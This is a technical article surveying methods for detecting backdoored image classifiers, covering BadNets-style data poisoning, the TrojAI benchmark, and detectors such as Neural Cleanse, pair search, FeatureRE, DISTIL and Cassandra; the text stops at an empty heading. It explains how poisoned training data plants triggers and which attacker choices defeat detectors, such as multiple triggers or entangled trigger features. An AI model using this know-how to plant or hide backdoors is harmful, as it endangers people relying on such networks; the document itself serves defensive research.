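# Detecting trojaned neural networks from adversarial perturbations and counterfactual attributions

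## Trojaned networks and the task of detecting them

A trojaned, or backdoored, neural network answers normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by an attacker when the input contains a hidden trigger. The trigger may be a coloured patch on a photograph, a filter over the whole picture or a phrase in a text. A network with no planted backdoor is called a clean network. Trojaned networks are a practical concern because many organisations get networks from contractors or public repositories and seldom receive the training data. They often do receive the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can use them to compute everything that happens inside the network. Researchers have tried to establish whether a tester who does not know the trigger can find signs of a backdoor in those computations, and how much better such a tester does than one who can only send inputs and read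 the answers.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

The standard demonstration uses road signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained Faster-RCNN, a network that finds and names objects in an image, on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Before training, they copied pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on each copied sign, relabelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training set. Stop signs are the source class, the class whose triggered images the network misclassifies, and speed-limit signs are the target class.

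They left the network's design alone. Training simply had two kinds of example to fit, and Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, write the quantity that such training minimises as a sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \ell\big(f(x), c_x\big) + \sum_{x_p} \ell\big(f(x_p), c_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ a clean image with true class $c_x$, $x_p$ an image with the trigger on it, and $c_t$ the target class. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the network gives the desired class a lower probability. The yellow square appears in every image in the second sum and none in the first, so weights that respond to the square can lower the second sum and leave the first almost unchanged.

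A network trained without the trojan classified 90.0% of clean test images correctly, and the trojaned one 89.3%. With the yellow square added, the trojaned network classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs (the attack success rate). A flower sticker worked better, with 90.2% accuracy on clean images and a 93.7% success rate. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

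A buyer who checks accuracy on held-out images will accept such a network, because those images contain no yellow squares and so test only the first sum, not the second. More images from the same source would not help. According to the *trojan* glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an effective attack needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation. The backdoor did lower accuracy on some clean images, though the average hid this. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 88.3% for the honestly trained network, 82.9% for the one backdoored with the yellow square, and 76.3% for the one with a picture of a bomb as its trigger. To notice the drop, a buyer would need an honestly trained network for comparison. Even that might not have been enough in the same team's experiments on handwritten digits, where the backdoor raised the error on clean images by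 at most 0.17 percentage points.

The backdoor was easier to see inside the network. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns) that were active only when the trigger was present. Those neurons kept responding to the trigger after a simulated customer had retrained the later layers to classify Swedish signs, and the trigger cut the Swedish network's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. Fine-tuning a downloaded network therefore can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. The team found the neurons by comparing activations on clean and triggered images, but a tester doesn't have the trigger and must find such neurons, or their effects, another way.

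### What the tester judges, and with what

A defender with the training data can search it for poisoned examples, and one already running the network can screen each input for a trigger. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, object that the training data is often unavailable and that monitoring a network in use is expensive and probably comes too late. A third option is to judge the finished network before anyone relies on it. This is what "detection" means in TrojAI, the US research programme that produced the field's main benchmark. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, also say it chose this task because buyers of third-party networks have little or no view of how the seller trained them. Removing a backdoor is a separate task, and it usually reduces accuracy, with no benefit if the network was clean.

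How hard it is to tell whether a network is trojaned depends on the tester's access to it. A tester with white-box access has the weights, and can therefore compute the activations (the output of each neuron on a given input) and the gradients (how much a class score would change for a tiny change in each pixel or neuron). One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. A tester with query-only access sees only the network's outputs. If the outputs include a probability for each class, the tester can estimate the gradient by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the probabilities change. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing them one at a time takes about that many queries for a single gradient. If the network returns only a label, the tester learns even less from each query, because most small changes leave the label unchanged.

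Comparisons between methods can easily overlook two other important resources, clean samples and reference networks. Clean samples are correctly labelled inputs without triggers. Both Sikka and colleagues and Huster and Ekwedike assume a small set of these, which seems fair, since a buyer needs some just to check accuracy. Reference networks are networks known to be clean or trojaned, used to train or calibrate the detector. They are much harder to obtain. TrojAI's early rounds supplied about a thousand, while someone with one purchased network may have none that resemble it. The organisers came to share this concern, and Reese and colleagues report that later rounds released fewer reference networks, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned.

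The attacker meanwhile has a good deal of freedom:

- The trigger can be a local patch, a filter over the whole image or something subtler. TrojAI also built triggers that work only in one position or only in one colour.
- The source classes can be one class, several or all of them. With a single source class, the same patch does nothing on other images. TrojAI's builders enforced this by putting the trigger on images of other classes and keeping the correct labels.
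- The target class can be any class, and one network can hold several triggers with different targets. TrojAI went up to four.
- The share of poisoned data can vary widely. On handwritten digits Gu and colleagues found that a larger share made the trigger more reliable and raised the error on clean images, and that 10% was enough.

An attacker can also edit the weights directly, without poisoning any data. Sikka and colleagues assume, however, that a useful trigger must survive small changes, because a sticker seen from a moving car looks slightly different from moment to moment. A trigger that tolerates variation is easier for a tester to find, since a rough approximation may set it off.

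### Perturbations and attributions

White-box detectors mostly rest on two computations. An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an input that alters the network's prediction. Huster and Ekwedike define it as

$$\delta(f,x) = \underset{\delta \in \Delta}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, for instance those that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network, after the change, still gives to its original prediction. The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent. The tester computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside $\Delta$ if it has strayed out, and repeats. A targeted version steps towards one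 chosen class.

An adversarial perturbation is normally computed for one image. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that changes the prediction on most images, and the tester finds it by optimising over many images together. A trigger patch that sends every class to one target is, in effect, a universal perturbation that somebody trained into the network. Clean networks have universal perturbations too, and Reese and colleagues describe these as very similar in behaviour to triggers. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, many of them caused by ordinary misclassification. Finding a perturbation that works is therefore weak evidence of a trojan. The tester also has to measure a property of the perturbation, such as its size or how well it works on new images, and show that clean networks rarely reach the same value.

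Attribution starts from a prediction and divides the credit for it. The simplest score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient:

$$A_i^{c}(x) = z_i \,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$, and $f_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, before the conversion into probabilities. Just before the output, the score is a weighted sum of activations, $f_c = \sum_i w_{ci} z_i + b_c$. The derivative is then the weight $w_{ci}$, and the attribution $w_{ci} z_i$ is exactly what neuron $i$ adds to the score. The tester can choose any class for $c$, including one that the network did not predict. On a clean picture of a stop sign, a neuron with activation 0.5 and a weight of 8 towards "speed limit" adds 4 to the speed-limit score, even though "stop" has a higher total score. An attribution for a class that the network did not predict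 is called a counterfactual attribution, and Sikka and colleagues use it to look for the neurons that encode a trigger.

Gradient times activation can fail where the network's response has levelled off. Suppose a score rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though the neuron raised the score from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual activation, then multiplying the average by the distance between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which matches the rise in the score. With many neurons, the attributions add up to the difference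 between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. The method requires computing the gradient at a few dozen points instead of one, and the result depends on the choice of baseline.

### The TrojAI benchmark, rounds 1 to 3

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020, and NIST ran the tests. For each early round, NIST published training networks labeled as trojaned or clean. Teams used these to build detectors and submitted them to NIST, which ran them on test networks that the teams never saw. NIST used a separate holdout set to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

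The first three rounds used synthetic traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. Half the networks in each round were trojaned, and every network classified clean images with over 99% accuracy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,008 |
| Test networks | 100 | 144 | 288 |
| Network designs | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| Classes per network | 5 | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
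| Triggers | polygons | polygons and five filters | polygons and five filters |
| Poisoned share of target-class images | about 10% or 50% | 1% to 50% | 1% to 50% |
| Clean examples per class | 100 | 10 or 20 | 10 or 20 |
| Adversarial training | no | no | yes |

The trigger in round 1 was a polygon of 3 to 12 sides in a single random colour, placed on the sign. The designers varied the polygon's size, the share of poisoned images and the network design, expecting to learn which of them made a trojan hard to find. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the record for that round, the detection scores showed no clear pattern against any of the three. The record also describes a software bug that left four training networks and two test networks marked as trojaned even though they contained no trigger.

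Round 2 was harder in several ways. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the trigger could now be one of five Instagram-style filters, such as a sepia tone, and the source could be one class, two classes or all of them. A filter changes nearly every pixel, which defeats any method that searches for a compact patch. The number of classes also now varied between networks, so detectors had to handle different numbers of outputs.

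NIST moved on to round 3 in October 2020, partly, as TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) explained, over concerns about false positives in the round 2 data. The new networks kept the design of round 2 and added adversarial training, in which the trainer perturbs some of the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly all the same. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* gives the settings: projected gradient descent or a cheaper method called "Fast is Better than Free", perturbations of up to 4, 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and 10% or 30% of the training batches attacked. The programme's reasoning was that a network hardened against accidental weaknesses should leave the planted one standing out more clearly. Sikka and colleagues draw a less comfortable conclusion, that adversarial training can dampen the very sensitivity that perturbation-based detectors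 measure. Round 3 scores are worth more than round 2 scores for that reason, at least for such detectors. (Huster and Ekwedike list 1,108 training networks for round 3, where NIST's record has 1,008.)

### Scoring a detector

A TrojAI detector returns the probability that a network is trojaned. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random trojaned network scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned network scores higher in eight of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

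Cross-entropy judges the probabilities themselves. With $y_j = 1$ for a trojaned network, $y_j = 0$ for a clean one and $p_j$ for the detector's answer, it is

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\,y_j \ln p_j + (1-y_j)\ln(1-p_j)\,\big]$$

A lower cross-entropy is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores $\ln 2$, or 0.693. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the round 1 goal as a score below 0.3465, half that figure. A detector would score 0.3465 if it always gave the right answer a probability of 71%. The detector's score on the six networks above is 0.43, which misses the goal. If it halved all its answers, the AUC would stay at 0.89 but the cross-entropy would rise to 0.68, hardly better than always answering 0.5.

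Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply on this measure. Giving a clean network a 0.99 probability of being trojaned produces a loss of 4.6 before averaging, and a probability of 1 produces an infinite loss. If NIST had left the two mislabelled test networks in round 1, a detector that correctly gave each of them 0.01 would have had an average loss 0.09 higher over 100 networks. Small test sets also add noise. One team passed on the round 1 holdout set with a loss of 0.28, but the 95% confidence interval was about 0.12 either way, which included the goal.

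Teams responded by clipping their answers away from 0 and 1. Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent significant time on calibration that did nothing to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure. But AUC only measures how well a detector ranks networks and doesn't supply a cut-off. Someone testing a single suspect network still has to choose one, and has little to base it on without reference networks.

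## Searching each class for an unusually small perturbation

The oldest white-box test needs no reference networks because it compares the classes of a single network with each other. For each class, the tester computes the smallest change that makes the network assign images of all the other classes to that class. A trojaned network's target class should need a much smaller change than the rest, because the attacker has already trained the network to respond to a small change, the trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector based on this idea, and most later work on trigger inversion (reconstructing a possible trigger by optimisation) follows its design.

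A search for the smallest perturbation that moves inputs into the target class should find one no larger than the trigger, since the trigger already has that effect. But the test works only if the clean classes require much larger perturbations, which isn't guaranteed.

### The mask and the pattern

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger with two arrays. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern $u$ holds a colour for each pixel. Together they turn an image $x$ into

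$$x'_{ijk} = (1-m_{ij})\,x_{ijk} + m_{ij}\,u_{ijk}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour channel. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel with the pattern, 0 leaves it alone, and anything between blends the two. A sticker needs only zeros and ones, but gradient descent needs values that can change smoothly. For each class $c_t$ in turn, the tester then solves

$$\min_{m,\,u}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\, c_t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}$$

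where $X$ is a set of clean images. The first term falls as more of the altered images go to $c_t$, and the second charges for every pixel that the mask covers. Wang and colleagues adjusted the weight $\lambda$ during the search to keep the candidate working on more than 99% of the images. The sum of the final mask values (its L1 norm) is the size that matters for the test, and is roughly the number of pixels replaced. Each step of the search uses the gradient with respect to $m$ and $u$, which query-only detectors such as DeepInspect and B3D have to manage without.

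### Picking out the odd class

The search produces one perturbation size per class, and the tester has to decide whether the smallest is small enough to be suspicious. Neural Cleanse measures the spread of the sizes by their median absolute deviation, which is the median of their distances from the median size. It multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes the result equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by this scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its size is below the median and its index is above 2.

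Suppose the perturbations for a network's five classes have sizes 95, 102, 88, 110 and 21. The median is 95, and the distances from it are 0, 7, 7, 15 and 74. Their median is 7, so the scaled deviation is 10.4. The last class has an index of 74 divided by 10.4, or 7.1, and the rule flags it. The next highest index is 1.4, for the fourth class.

A test based on the mean and standard deviation would have missed the trojan. The five sizes have a mean of 83.2 and a standard deviation of 35.7, so the last class is only 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. The outlier is harder to detect this way because it lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation, whereas a single extreme value has little effect on a median.

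Wang and colleagues say that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. That figure applies to a single class, but the test wrongly flags a clean network if the index of any class exceeds 2. Under a normal distribution, a clean class has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. For a clean network with ten classes, the chance that at least one does is about 21%, even before allowing for the error in estimating the spread from ten values.

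In their own experiments the rule made no such mistakes. They trojaned four networks that classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, using a white square over about 1% of the image. They also tested two face-recognition networks that another team had trojaned with triggers designed to excite chosen neurons. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The searches used training images, which a buyer rarely has, but searches using half of the test images also separated the two groups. In two of the trojaned networks the rule flagged clean classes as well as the target, including 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face network. The experiments covered only six trojaned networks, all with patch triggers that worked on every source class.

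### Testing every pair of classes

A backdoor with one source class breaks the logic of Neural Cleanse, because a search for a change that works on all the other classes as well can return something much larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggested searching each pair of source and target classes separately, and found a backdoor that way in one digit network. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, made the pair search into a full detector. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, they look for

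$$\min_{v}\; \lVert v\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+v)=t\big] \;\ge\; \pi$$

Here $D_s$ is the set of clean images from class $s$, and $v$ is one perturbation added to all of them. The fraction on the left is the share of these images that the network assigns to $t$. It must reach $\pi$, usually 80%. The share moves in jumps as single images change class, so it has no useful gradient. Xiang and colleagues instead raise the average probability of $t$, starting from $v=0$ and stopping as soon as the share reaches $\pi$. The search doesn't penalise a large $v$, but $v$ tends to stay small because it starts from zero and the search stops early. The search also uses no mask, so it requires no assumption about the trigger's shape or position.

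A network with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs of classes, or 90 for ten classes. Xiang and colleagues take the reciprocal of each pair's perturbation size, $r = 1/\lVert v\rVert$, so that an unusually small perturbation gives an unusually large value. They then fit a Gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with a long right tail, to estimate how $r$ is distributed for clean pairs. If the attacker chose one target class, at most $K-1$ of the values can come from the backdoor, so they fit only the $(K-1)^2$ smallest, 81 of the 90. Since some of the nine omitted values may be clean, they treat the 81 as draws from a distribution cut off at the smallest omitted value. Fitting all 90 lets the backdoor's own values stretch the tail, which hides the backdoor. When Xiang and colleagues tried this, their detection rates fell from between 92% and 100% to between 44% and 52%.

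The final statistic is the probability that the largest of all the clean values would be at least as large as the one observed:

$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

Here $G(r)$ is the fitted probability that a single clean pair has a value of at most $r$. The detector calls the network trojaned if $p$ is below 0.05. The exponent corrects for the number of pairs, whereas the Neural Cleanse rule doesn't correct for the number of classes. If a single clean pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching $r_{\max}$, then $p$ for ten classes, which form 90 pairs, would be $1-0.999^{90}$, or 0.086, and the detector wouldn't flag the network. It would flag the network only if that chance were below about 1 in 1,750.

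Xiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Twenty-five were clean, and the others had triggers that are hard to see, either a change to four pixels or a chessboard pattern that altered brightness by about half a percent of its range. The detectors had 100 clean images per class. The table shows what share of each group of 25 networks the basic version of each detector judged correctly.

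| | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair search | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 36% | 16% | 100% | 84% |

The pair search had the harder task because it had to identify the correct source and target classes, while Neural Cleanse had to identify only the target. But the triggers were small additive changes, which are what the pair search looks for. Xiang and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse with a fixed $\lambda$ and a target of misclassifying 80% of images, whereas its designers adjusted $\lambda$ to keep that rate above 99%. The gap for single-source backdoors is too wide for these differences to explain easily, and it fits the earlier reasoning. Neural Cleanse's 16% false-alarm rate on clean networks is also fairly close to the 21% expected under a normal distribution.

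Backdoors with one source class often leaked to other classes. In many networks where automobiles were the only source class, the trigger also caused images of several other classes to be classified as "truck". Leakage helps any test that pools the classes, and may explain why Neural Cleanse found a few single-source backdoors. An attacker can limit it by training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, as TrojAI's builders did.

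The pair search took 698 seconds per network on average, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse, even though it runs $K-1$ times as many searches. Each search uses the images of one class instead of $K-1$ classes, and a change that has to work on only one class is usually easier to find. Wang and colleagues had expected the computation to grow by a factor of $K$, which would be right if every search processed the same number of images. On the four-pixel networks, the detector found over 80% of the backdoors with ten clean images per class, and its accuracy levelled off above 25 images per class.

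### Where the search fails

Large triggers are the most obvious difficulty. On 32-by-32 traffic signs, Wang and colleagues found that the recovered trigger grew with the planted one. Once the planted square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, they could no longer distinguish the target class from the others. A filter is even harder to detect because it changes the whole image, so there is no small mask to find. It also computes each new colour from the old one, whereas the pattern $u$ is the same for every image.

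A backdoor planted with a large trigger can sometimes be activated by a much smaller perturbation. Xiang and colleagues planted a chessboard six times as strong as before, with a Euclidean norm of 1.2, which is close to the 1.24 or so that clean pairs needed. The detector still found all 25 backdoors, because the networks had learned to respond to a much fainter chessboard, with a norm of about 0.10. Xiang and colleagues don't expect this to carry over to visible objects, such as glasses on a face, and designed a separate detector for them. Their additive search also missed a patch that replaces pixels instead of adding to them, but it succeeded when they moved the search from the pixels to the output of the first convolutional layer.

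When a network has few classes, the rule has few sizes to compare. Suppose a clean network has sizes 94, 95, 96, 97 and 88. The median is 95 and the scaled deviation is 1.48, so the last class has an index of 4.7, and the rule flags it for being 7% smaller than the median. Networks in TrojAI's first round had five classes. For a network of that size, the pair search has 20 values and fits the curve to 16 of them, so it has more data overall but still too little in the tail.

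An attacker can also plant triggers for several classes so that no single class stands out as an outlier. Wang and colleagues found that their outlier rule stopped working on the 43-class sign network once more than eight classes had their own triggers. The search still recovered all of those triggers, and a person inspecting them could have spotted the problem. The pair search assumes a single target class.

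Having more classes gives a better estimate of the spread of perturbation sizes, but the search takes longer. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, on the face network with 1,283 classes, and up to 17 days on the networks with 2,622 classes. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping each search early, finishing only the 100 most suspicious classes, and using another 100 chosen at random to estimate the spread. The anomaly index barely changed: it was 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search.

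The recovered perturbation may also have little to do with the planted trigger. In a clean network, two similar classes can lie so close together that a small change moves images from one to the other. Xiang and colleagues correct for this when the network already confuses the classes on clean images. They trace how the share of misclassified images grows with the perturbation's size, extrapolate back to a share of zero, and add the missing distance to that size. The correction doesn't help with classes that are similar but rarely confused.

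The search can correctly flag a trojaned network but recover the wrong trigger. For the networks that Wang and colleagues poisoned themselves, it returned a patch in the right place, though often smaller or differently coloured. For the two networks from the other team, it returned triggers in a different place, with sizes of 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the real ones. The recovered and real triggers also activated mostly different neurons, so a repair based on the recovered trigger can leave the real one working. In one of these networks, removing the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger cut that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

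### Searching among the features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presents FeatureRE, which handles filter triggers by limiting the size of the change in the features, the activations of the last convolutional layer, instead of in the pixels. A filter changes each image differently but has to make the network give the same answer every time. Wang, Mei and colleagues found that the neurons most responsible for that answer took nearly the same values on all triggered images. Fixing those neurons' values and leaving the rest free defines a flat surface in the space of activations, which they call a hyperplane.

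Write the network as $f(x)=h(g(x))$, where $g$ computes the features and $h$ turns them into a prediction. The tester looks for an image transformation $T$ and a mask $m$ over features that solve

$$\min_{T,\,m}\; \sum_{x} \ell\Big(h\big((1-m)\odot g(x) + m\odot \bar z\big),\; c_t\Big), \qquad \bar z = \operatorname{mean}_x\big(m\odot g(T(x))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The expression inside $h$ takes the features of a clean image and overwrites the masked ones with $\bar z$, their average value on transformed images. The search has three limits: the transformed image must stay close to the original, the masked features must vary little from one transformed image to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. The transformation is itself a small neural network (a U-Net, which takes in an image and puts out another), so it can represent a filter or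 a warp as well as a patch.

If the overwritten features send more than 80% of images to the target class, FeatureRE classifies the network as trojaned. It doesn't compare classes, so it avoids the problem of having too few to compare, but its result depends on the limits the tester sets. Wang, Mei and colleagues varied each limit in turn in tests on 20 trojaned and 20 clean networks, and accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%. The loosest limit on the distance between images gave three false alarms, and the tightest gave none.

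FeatureRE has a reported average accuracy of 93% with ten clean images per class. On CIFAR-10 networks with a filter as the trigger, it found 18 of 20 backdoors and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. K-Arm, a pixel-based detector that concentrates its search on the most promising classes, found none of those 20 backdoors. When the triggers were ordinary patches, both methods found all 20 backdoors, but FeatureRE wrongly flagged one clean network and K-Arm flagged none.

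FeatureRE's main assumption is that the trigger's features are independent of everything else in the image. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested this by training networks with an extra penalty that mixes the trigger's features with the rest, and FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%. These networks were also less accurate on clean images (87.4%, against 94.3% for networks with an ordinary backdoor), which a buyer might well notice.

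### Searching with an image generator

A more flexible search can also find more changes that fool a clean network. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) argues that searches over pixels often end in adversarial noise instead of a trigger. It uses a diffusion model to generate the candidate trigger, starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Because the diffusion model was trained on millions of ordinary images, it is less likely than a free search over pixels to produce fine-grained noise.

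At each of 50 steps, DISTIL shifts the picture $x$ in the direction

$$\nabla_{x}\,\log\frac{f(t\mid x)}{f(s\mid x)}$$

which raises the suspect network's probability for the target class $t$ relative to the source class $s$. It also adds random noise to the network's input at every step, so that a fragile solution which depends on exact pixel values will not survive. If the network gives the finished picture a high enough probability of belonging to $t$, the picture becomes the candidate trigger $\delta_{st}$. If not, DISTIL tries again, up to five times. It then adds the candidate to clean images of the source class and measures how far their predictions move:

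$$S_{st} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_s}\big[\,f(t\mid x+\delta_{st}) - f(s\mid x+\delta_{st})\,\big]$$

The network's score is the largest $S_{st}$ over all pairs. DISTIL scores a candidate by its effect on other images, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the candidate's size.

Only drawing the candidate is "data-free", though Mirzaei and colleagues apply the term to the whole method. Computing the score requires clean images from the source class. They also used TrojAI's training networks as reference networks to choose settings such as the strength of the added noise. With fixed settings, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the TrojAI round.

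DISTIL's average accuracy was 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a collection of networks with many kinds of trigger, and 81.4% over six rounds of TrojAI. In the DISTIL paper's tests, Neural Cleanse reached 72.1% on TrojAI's round 1, 63.0% on round 2, which introduced filters, and 61.4% on round 3. The best evidence for the diffusion model comes from an experiment that changed only the search method. With clean images guiding both versions, replacing the generator with a direct search over pixels lowered accuracy by 10 to 26.5 points. But a well-designed pixel search can still be more accurate on patches. K-Arm scored higher than DISTIL on rounds 0, 1 and 3, with 90.0% against 82.9% on round 1.

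Running the generator for every pair of classes is slow, so Mirzaei and colleagues also offer a version that tries only one source class per target. It picks the source whose average features are least like the target's, reasoning that only a strong shortcut could connect two such different classes. This version lost 2.3 to 5.6 points in their own results, although they describe its detection power as unchanged. They also adapted DISTIL to networks that locate objects in a scene, by rewarding pictures that push the predicted boxes towards a corner. Its accuracy on these networks was 63.7%, higher than any of the 11 other detectors they tried but too low to settle whether a particular network is safe.

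## Training a classifier on perturbations and weights of known networks

The searches described so far compare a network's classes with one another or apply a fixed cut-off, which may not suit every network design. A tester who has many reference networks known to be trojaned or clean can instead train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then apply it to the suspect network. The classifier uses the same features for every network, and these can come from adversarial perturbations or directly from the weights.

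### Three hypotheses about universal perturbations

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, took the features from universal perturbations. The number of these doesn't grow with the number of classes, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class. The detector rests on three hypotheses about a trojaned network:

- Its decision boundaries, where the prediction changes from one class to another, have moved to make room for the poisoned examples. A universal perturbation has to push images across these boundaries, so it should look different in trojaned and clean networks.
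- Training on the trigger has made the network more responsive to local patterns. The perturbation should therefore have a region that is unusually strong and reflects the trigger's shape.
- The network is easier to fool, so a weaker perturbation should be enough to change most predictions.

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *Cassandra*, argued that trojaned networks should be easier to fool. The trigger covers few pixels and changes the prediction on nearly every image, so nearly every image must lie within a few changed pixels of a decision boundary. But this distance is measured in the number of pixels changed, while Cassandra limits how far the pixel values move. Suppose a patch covers 1% of a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and moves the values there by their full range, from 0 to 1. It changes about 1,500 values and has a Euclidean norm of about 39. Moving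 every value in the image by 4 of the 255 brightness levels gives a norm of only about 6. A faint perturbation spread over the whole image may therefore not reach a boundary that a patch can reach. If the backdoor has one source class, the argument also applies only to images of that class. The hypothesis therefore needs experimental support, and Xiang and colleagues' chessboard networks provide some, since they responded to a much fainter pattern than the planted one.

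### From a perturbation to a probability

Cassandra looks for one perturbation $v$ that changes the prediction on at least 80% of images and stays within a size limit $\xi$:

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x+v)\neq y\big]\;\ge\;0.8 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert v\rVert_p\le \xi$$

Here $y$ is the image's correct class, and the probability on the left is the fooling rate. The search relies on DeepFool, a method for finding the decision boundary nearest to an image. DeepFool treats the network as linear close to the image. If the network predicts class $c$, the distance to the boundary with class $k$ is then approximately

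$$d_k(x)=\frac{f_c(x)-f_k(x)}{\lVert\nabla f_c(x)-\nabla f_k(x)\rVert_2}$$

where $f_c$ and $f_k$ are the raw class scores and the gradients are with respect to the pixels. If class $c$ leads by 2, and the lead shrinks by 4 per unit of distance in the best direction, the boundary is 0.5 away. DeepFool steps towards the nearest boundary and repeats the calculation, because the network isn't really linear.

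The tester builds a universal perturbation $v$ by working through the images in small batches. For images on which $v$ doesn't yet fool the network, the tester adds to $v$ the step that would carry them across a decision boundary, then shrinks $v$ if it exceeds the size limit. The search ends when the fooling rate reaches 80% or the iterations run out.

Cassandra does this under two kinds of limit. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel value, which favours perturbations spread over the whole image. An L2 limit caps the Euclidean norm and so allows strong changes in a few places. The L∞ and L2 perturbations go into separate streams of a two-stream network, and each stream produces:

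- 256 numbers that describe the strongest region. Cassandra converts the perturbation to greyscale, slides a window of 50 by 50 pixels across it, and keeps the position with the largest sum of absolute values. A small neural network then summarises those 2,500 pixels.
- 1,280 numbers that describe the whole perturbation. These come from MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs.
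- The perturbation's attack difficulty, a single number defined below.

A final layer converts the 3,074 numbers from both streams into a probability that the network is trojaned. Cassandra splits the clean images into ten batches, repeats the process for each, and averages the ten probabilities.

### Attack difficulty

Zhang and colleagues define the attack difficulty of a perturbation as

$$\gamma=\frac{E}{S},\qquad E=\lVert v\rVert_1$$

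The energy $E$ is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and $S$ is the success rate. For a universal perturbation, $S$ is the fooling rate, and for a targeted one, it is the share of images that the network assigns to the target class.

Cassandra's searches can end at quite different fooling rates, so it needs to account for them when comparing energies. Suppose the searches on two networks both end with an energy of 100, but one perturbation fools 50% of images and the other 90%. Energy alone would rank the networks as equally easy to fool, but their attack difficulties are 200 and 111, which correctly ranks the second as easier. Neural Cleanse doesn't need this correction because it keeps the success rate above 99% for every class, which makes its trigger sizes comparable.

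Zhang and colleagues tracked the searches on a few randomly chosen networks. Attack difficulty separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones within a couple of iterations. Energy and fooling rate both rose as the search went on, but neither clearly separated the two groups.

Dividing by the success rate is only a rough correction, because it assumes the success rate grows in proportion to energy. If an energy of 40 fools a network on 50% of images and an energy of 100 fools it on 90%, its attack difficulty is either 80 or 111, depending on when the search stops. A tester comparing networks should therefore use the same stopping rule for all of them.

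### How well Cassandra worked

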